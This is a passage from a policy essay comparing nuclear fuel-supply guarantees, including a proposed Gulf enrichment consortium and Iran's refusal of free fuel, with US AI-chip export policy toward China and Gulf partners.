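Urenco is based on an agreement between the British, German and Dutch governments. The Arms Control Association prefers this to Eurodif's arrangement in one respect, because Eurodif's foreign partners had no access to the technology and so could not easily judge decisions such as whether to invest in new machines. But withholding the technology also made Eurodif safe. Urenco's partners share more, and Khan's theft of its centrifuge designs shows the risk of spreading sensitive knowledge among more people and sites.

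A black-box plant, with sealed machines that the supplier maintains, is supposed to avoid this choice. Such plants already work between friendly governments. Payne Institute's *The Uranium Fuel Cycle under a U.S. Nuclear Renaissance* notes that America's only commercial-scale enrichment plant is foreign-owned. The owner, Urenco, does not give its American hosts the centrifuge designs. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the approach viable.

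That report applies it to a German proposal, the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, under which a host country would hand over a site to the IAEA and a group of states would finance a plant there. It describes the plan as one of the more unrealistic proposals, but also as a useful model for a world preparing to give up nuclear weapons. Sealing the machines protects their designs, but a government that expelled the operators would still have working centrifuges until they broke down. The host's reliability therefore matters almost as much as it does for a national plant.

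Russia tried a looser version at Angarsk, where it founded an enrichment centre with Kazakhstan in 2007. Members get assured access to enrichment but no technology, and they do not have to give up their own programmes. Armenia and Ukraine joined later, but a share in a Russian company offers a member little protection if Russia invades it, as it then did Ukraine.

### The Gulf consortium

In June 2025, while the United States and Iran were negotiating, the Princeton researchers Frank von Hippel, Alexander Glaser, Zia Mian and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, proposed a shared enrichment programme for the Persian Gulf. The group had long favoured this approach. In Princeton University's *After the Deal* (2015), Glaser said that multinational control "may offer the only realistic way" to stop weapons capability from spreading.

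Schram (2025), in *Peace through power*, summarises the division of labour:

- Iran would develop and build the centrifuges.
- Oman would host the enrichment plant, with Iranian staff and IAEA monitoring.
- Saudi Arabia would mine the uranium, convert it to gas and store the enriched product.
- The Emirates would host the headquarters, with offices for other members, perhaps including Egypt and Turkey.

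Von Hippel said Urenco and the joint inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina had inspired the idea of shared enrichment, according to Responsible Statecraft's *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*. The partners' experts would visit one another's facilities, so both Iran's neighbours and the IAEA would be watching Iran. Saudi Arabia might also feel less need for its own plant.

The plan's members each fail the reactor test alone, but together they come close to passing it. The four Emirati reactors have a capacity of about 5.6 gigawatts, Bushehr has 1 gigawatt, and the two reactors that Saudi Arabia plans would add 2.8. Their combined capacity would nearly match that of the ten large reactors in The American Interest's estimate. But they would need about 1.2 million SWU of enrichment a year. All of Iran's centrifuges before the 2025 bombing could have supplied less than a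 tenth of that, so a consortium using Iranian machines would have to expand enormously or remain mostly symbolic.

Iran would also keep its centrifuge factories and skilled operators, and someone would have to verify that every centrifuge went to Oman. In return, no one would enrich uranium in Iran, so any hidden plant there would be much harder to explain away.

The negotiators had taken up a similar idea in May 2025, but they could not agree where the plant should be. American proposals varied between banning enrichment in Iran and allowing a low level there until plants elsewhere were ready. An Iranian official said that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering but one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". Von Hippel had earlier suggested putting the plant on an island in the Gulf. If the island belonged to Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft, each government could tell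 its public that it had won. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, before the two sides settled the question.

### What did Iran's refusal of free fuel show?

American negotiators made a simpler offer in early 2026. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said they had proposed that Iran forgo enrichment for ten years while the United States paid for its fuel. The White House also said it had offered to lift sanctions and invest in a joint civilian programme if Iran dismantled its enrichment plants, according to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026). Iran refused, which Witkoff took as proof that it had "no notion of doing anything other than retaining enrichment" to make weapons, as quoted in Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’*.

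Refusing guaranteed supply is good evidence of a weapons motive only if a state without that motive would probably have accepted. Suppose an observer initially thinks a state is equally likely to want a weapons option or only secure fuel, and that a state wanting a weapons option would refuse 95 times in 100. If a state wanting only fuel distrusts the supplier so much that it would refuse 70 times in 100, a refusal raises the observer's estimate of a weapons motive from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent. If that state trusted the supplier and would refuse just 10 times in 100, the estimate would rise to about 90 per cent.

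Iran had plenty of reason to distrust the United States, which had abandoned the 2015 deal and bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, soon after making the offer. Iran would also have had to dismantle its plants at the start, while the fuel would have run out long before the end of the reactor's working life. Iran already had a fuel supplier for its Bushehr power plant.

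The fuel was not worth much either. At the 2010 value of the Russian reserve, about $2.1 million a tonne, ten years' uranium for one large reactor would cost roughly $420 million before fabrication into fuel rods, a small sum compared with the value of lifting sanctions, which was also on offer. Iran refused both, so it is very hard to believe that it valued enrichment mainly as a way to save money on fuel. It might still have wanted a weapons option, a bargaining asset, insurance or recognition of its rights, and the refusal is little evidence of which. Mousavian told Responsible Statecraft that denying Iran a right other treaty members enjoy "constitutes a national humiliation". Witkoff himself recalled in Fox News' *Trump’s special envoy to the Middle East explains how Iran negotiations fell* that Iran had treated the offer as an affront.

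Witkoff's technical judgment is also open to doubt. He said Iran's stock of fuel for the Tehran research reactor could otherwise serve only as a step towards weapons-grade uranium. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* argues that finished fuel is less dangerous than uranium gas, because Iran would have to turn the 45 kilograms of fuel back into gas before enriching it.

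A fairer test would be to store several years' worth of finished fuel in Iran, from more than one supplier, before Iran dismantled anything. This would be reasonably safe, for the reason already given about finished fuel. If Iran refused those terms, it would be much harder to argue that its motive was purely civilian. The June 2026 memorandum went back to general incentives, promising large economic benefits if Iran signed a final nuclear deal, according to Axios' *READ* (2026).

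Washington has also weakened its case by treating countries inconsistently. Mintz and Sharp (2026) point out in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* that the administration demands zero enrichment in Iran while tolerating its spread to South Korea and perhaps Saudi Arabia. A fuel guarantee is less attractive to a state that would have to give up enrichment when its neighbour may get guaranteed fuel and an enrichment plant.

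### Would American accelerators slow China's own industry?

The United States has never promised China a supply of AI chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several Trump administration officials argue that sales can serve the same purpose as a guarantee. Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips, so Huawei may lose an order for each one they buy. Huawei then has less money and fewer customers to help it find faults. Programmers also keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, instead of improving Huawei's. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

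The opposing argument is that Chinese companies will use the chips while their government goes on building factories. Allen and Goldston describe how Nvidia sold China slightly weaker versions of its restricted chips after October 2022. The US Commerce Department later concluded that these provided "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train R1, whose release in January 2025 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was "never" money but the ban on advanced chips. If that was true, selling it chips would remove its main obstacle.

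The Chinese state paid for domestic chips through its 2014 chip fund even though foreign ones were available. The foreign chips did keep most customers from buying domestic ones, and Huang said that Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced accelerators. Sales of foreign chips therefore seem to weaken commercial demand for Chinese chips without weakening the government's determination to make them.

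Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chips, which prevented a clean test of the argument. In July 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it could resume selling the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then urged Chinese firms not to buy it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to late October, less than a thousandth of its revenue.

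The H200 was a better offer because it was much more powerful. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and a rule issued in January caps the volume at half of what American customers buy. Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs had told its agents the chip could not enter the country, and then that Beijing had approved a first batch. Beijing seems to want to cover a shortage without letting its companies become dependent again. In late 2026 Washington was still reviewing such sales case by case.

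Sales to China hurt Huawei mainly if it has chips it cannot sell. In 2026 it had none, as its shelved export plans show, so an imported accelerator adds to China's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. Half a million H200s would equal about 57 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. The argument for sales would be stronger if Huawei had idle factories, and its point about software has some merit even now. But the seller gives up a large, immediate advantage in computing power for a slow, uncertain effect on programmers' habits.

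### Computing for partners

The United States makes a more generous offer to friendly countries. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that the United States should keep the most capable AI data centres at home and in its closest allies, while providing partners with computing power just below that level. She fears that relying mainly on restrictions will drive other countries towards a Chinese supply chain. She also recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications so that they have less reason to want their own frontier-scale computing. She would still deny China any computing power that gave it a meaningful military or strategic advantage.

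The Trump administration has moved in this direction. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and a Saudi agreement that included more than $80 billion in AI investments. A presidential order that July set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Deliveries have been slower than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi.

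These programmes probably compete more with Chinese accelerators and cloud services than with new fabs, since neither Gulf state was close to making advanced chips. Japan is a better test because it is an American ally with easy access to Nvidia's products, yet its government is still spending trillions of yen on Rapidus. European governments want their own AI chips too. Their risk, as the AI Diffusion Rule showed, is that access might end. Egan proposes technical measures to protect the privacy of partners' data, which would reduce the risk of spying but not of a cutoff.

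Renting computing power is the least secure form of access for the customer, because the supplier keeps the machines. It would be like leasing reactor fuel that the owner could switch off from another country. This control helps a supplier worried about misuse, but it makes the arrangement hard to describe as a guarantee.

### What makes a guarantee credible?

A buyer of enriched uranium can choose among large suppliers in Russia, China and western Europe, whose governments seldom all agree on whom to punish. A chip buyer has less choice, because Nvidia and its American rivals are all subject to the US government, and TSMC makes nearly all of their best chips. Huawei is not yet much of an alternative outside China because it has so few chips left to export.

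The supplier's record matters as much as the number of suppliers. The United States gave buyers one reason for doubt when it mishandled enrichment orders in 1974, and it has changed its policy on chips faster. It restricted Nvidia's H800 a year after issuing the rule the chip was designed to satisfy, and reversed its position on the H20 even sooner. Companies would be reluctant to build a data centre around a chip that might be banned before construction ends. America's experience as a buyer also supports the case for national capacity. It bought Russian enriched uranium for decades because it was cheap, and is now paying to avoid relying on it.

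A buyer can protect itself from an unreliable supplier by stockpiling. Enriched uranium keeps for decades, and ten years' fuel for one reactor weighs only about 200 tonnes. Chips lose value much faster, but better methods let an existing stock do more over time. Egan cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, so after two years the same chips could train a model that would once have needed eight times as many. DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100s that it had stockpiled before the 2022 controls. A stockpile can keep a hospital's or a bank's AI running for years, but it cannot keep a laboratory level with rivals who buy newer and larger clusters every year.

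No outside body holds a reserve of AI accelerators as the IAEA does of uranium, and such a reserve would be far more expensive. A stock of 100,000 at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Replacing the chips every four years would bring the total to $15 billion over two decades, a hundred times what donors gave for the fuel bank. An international body could instead run a data centre and sell time on it, so that the chips earned money before they went out of date. But it would still need a supplier willing to sell it new chips and a host country that would not cut off the data centre.
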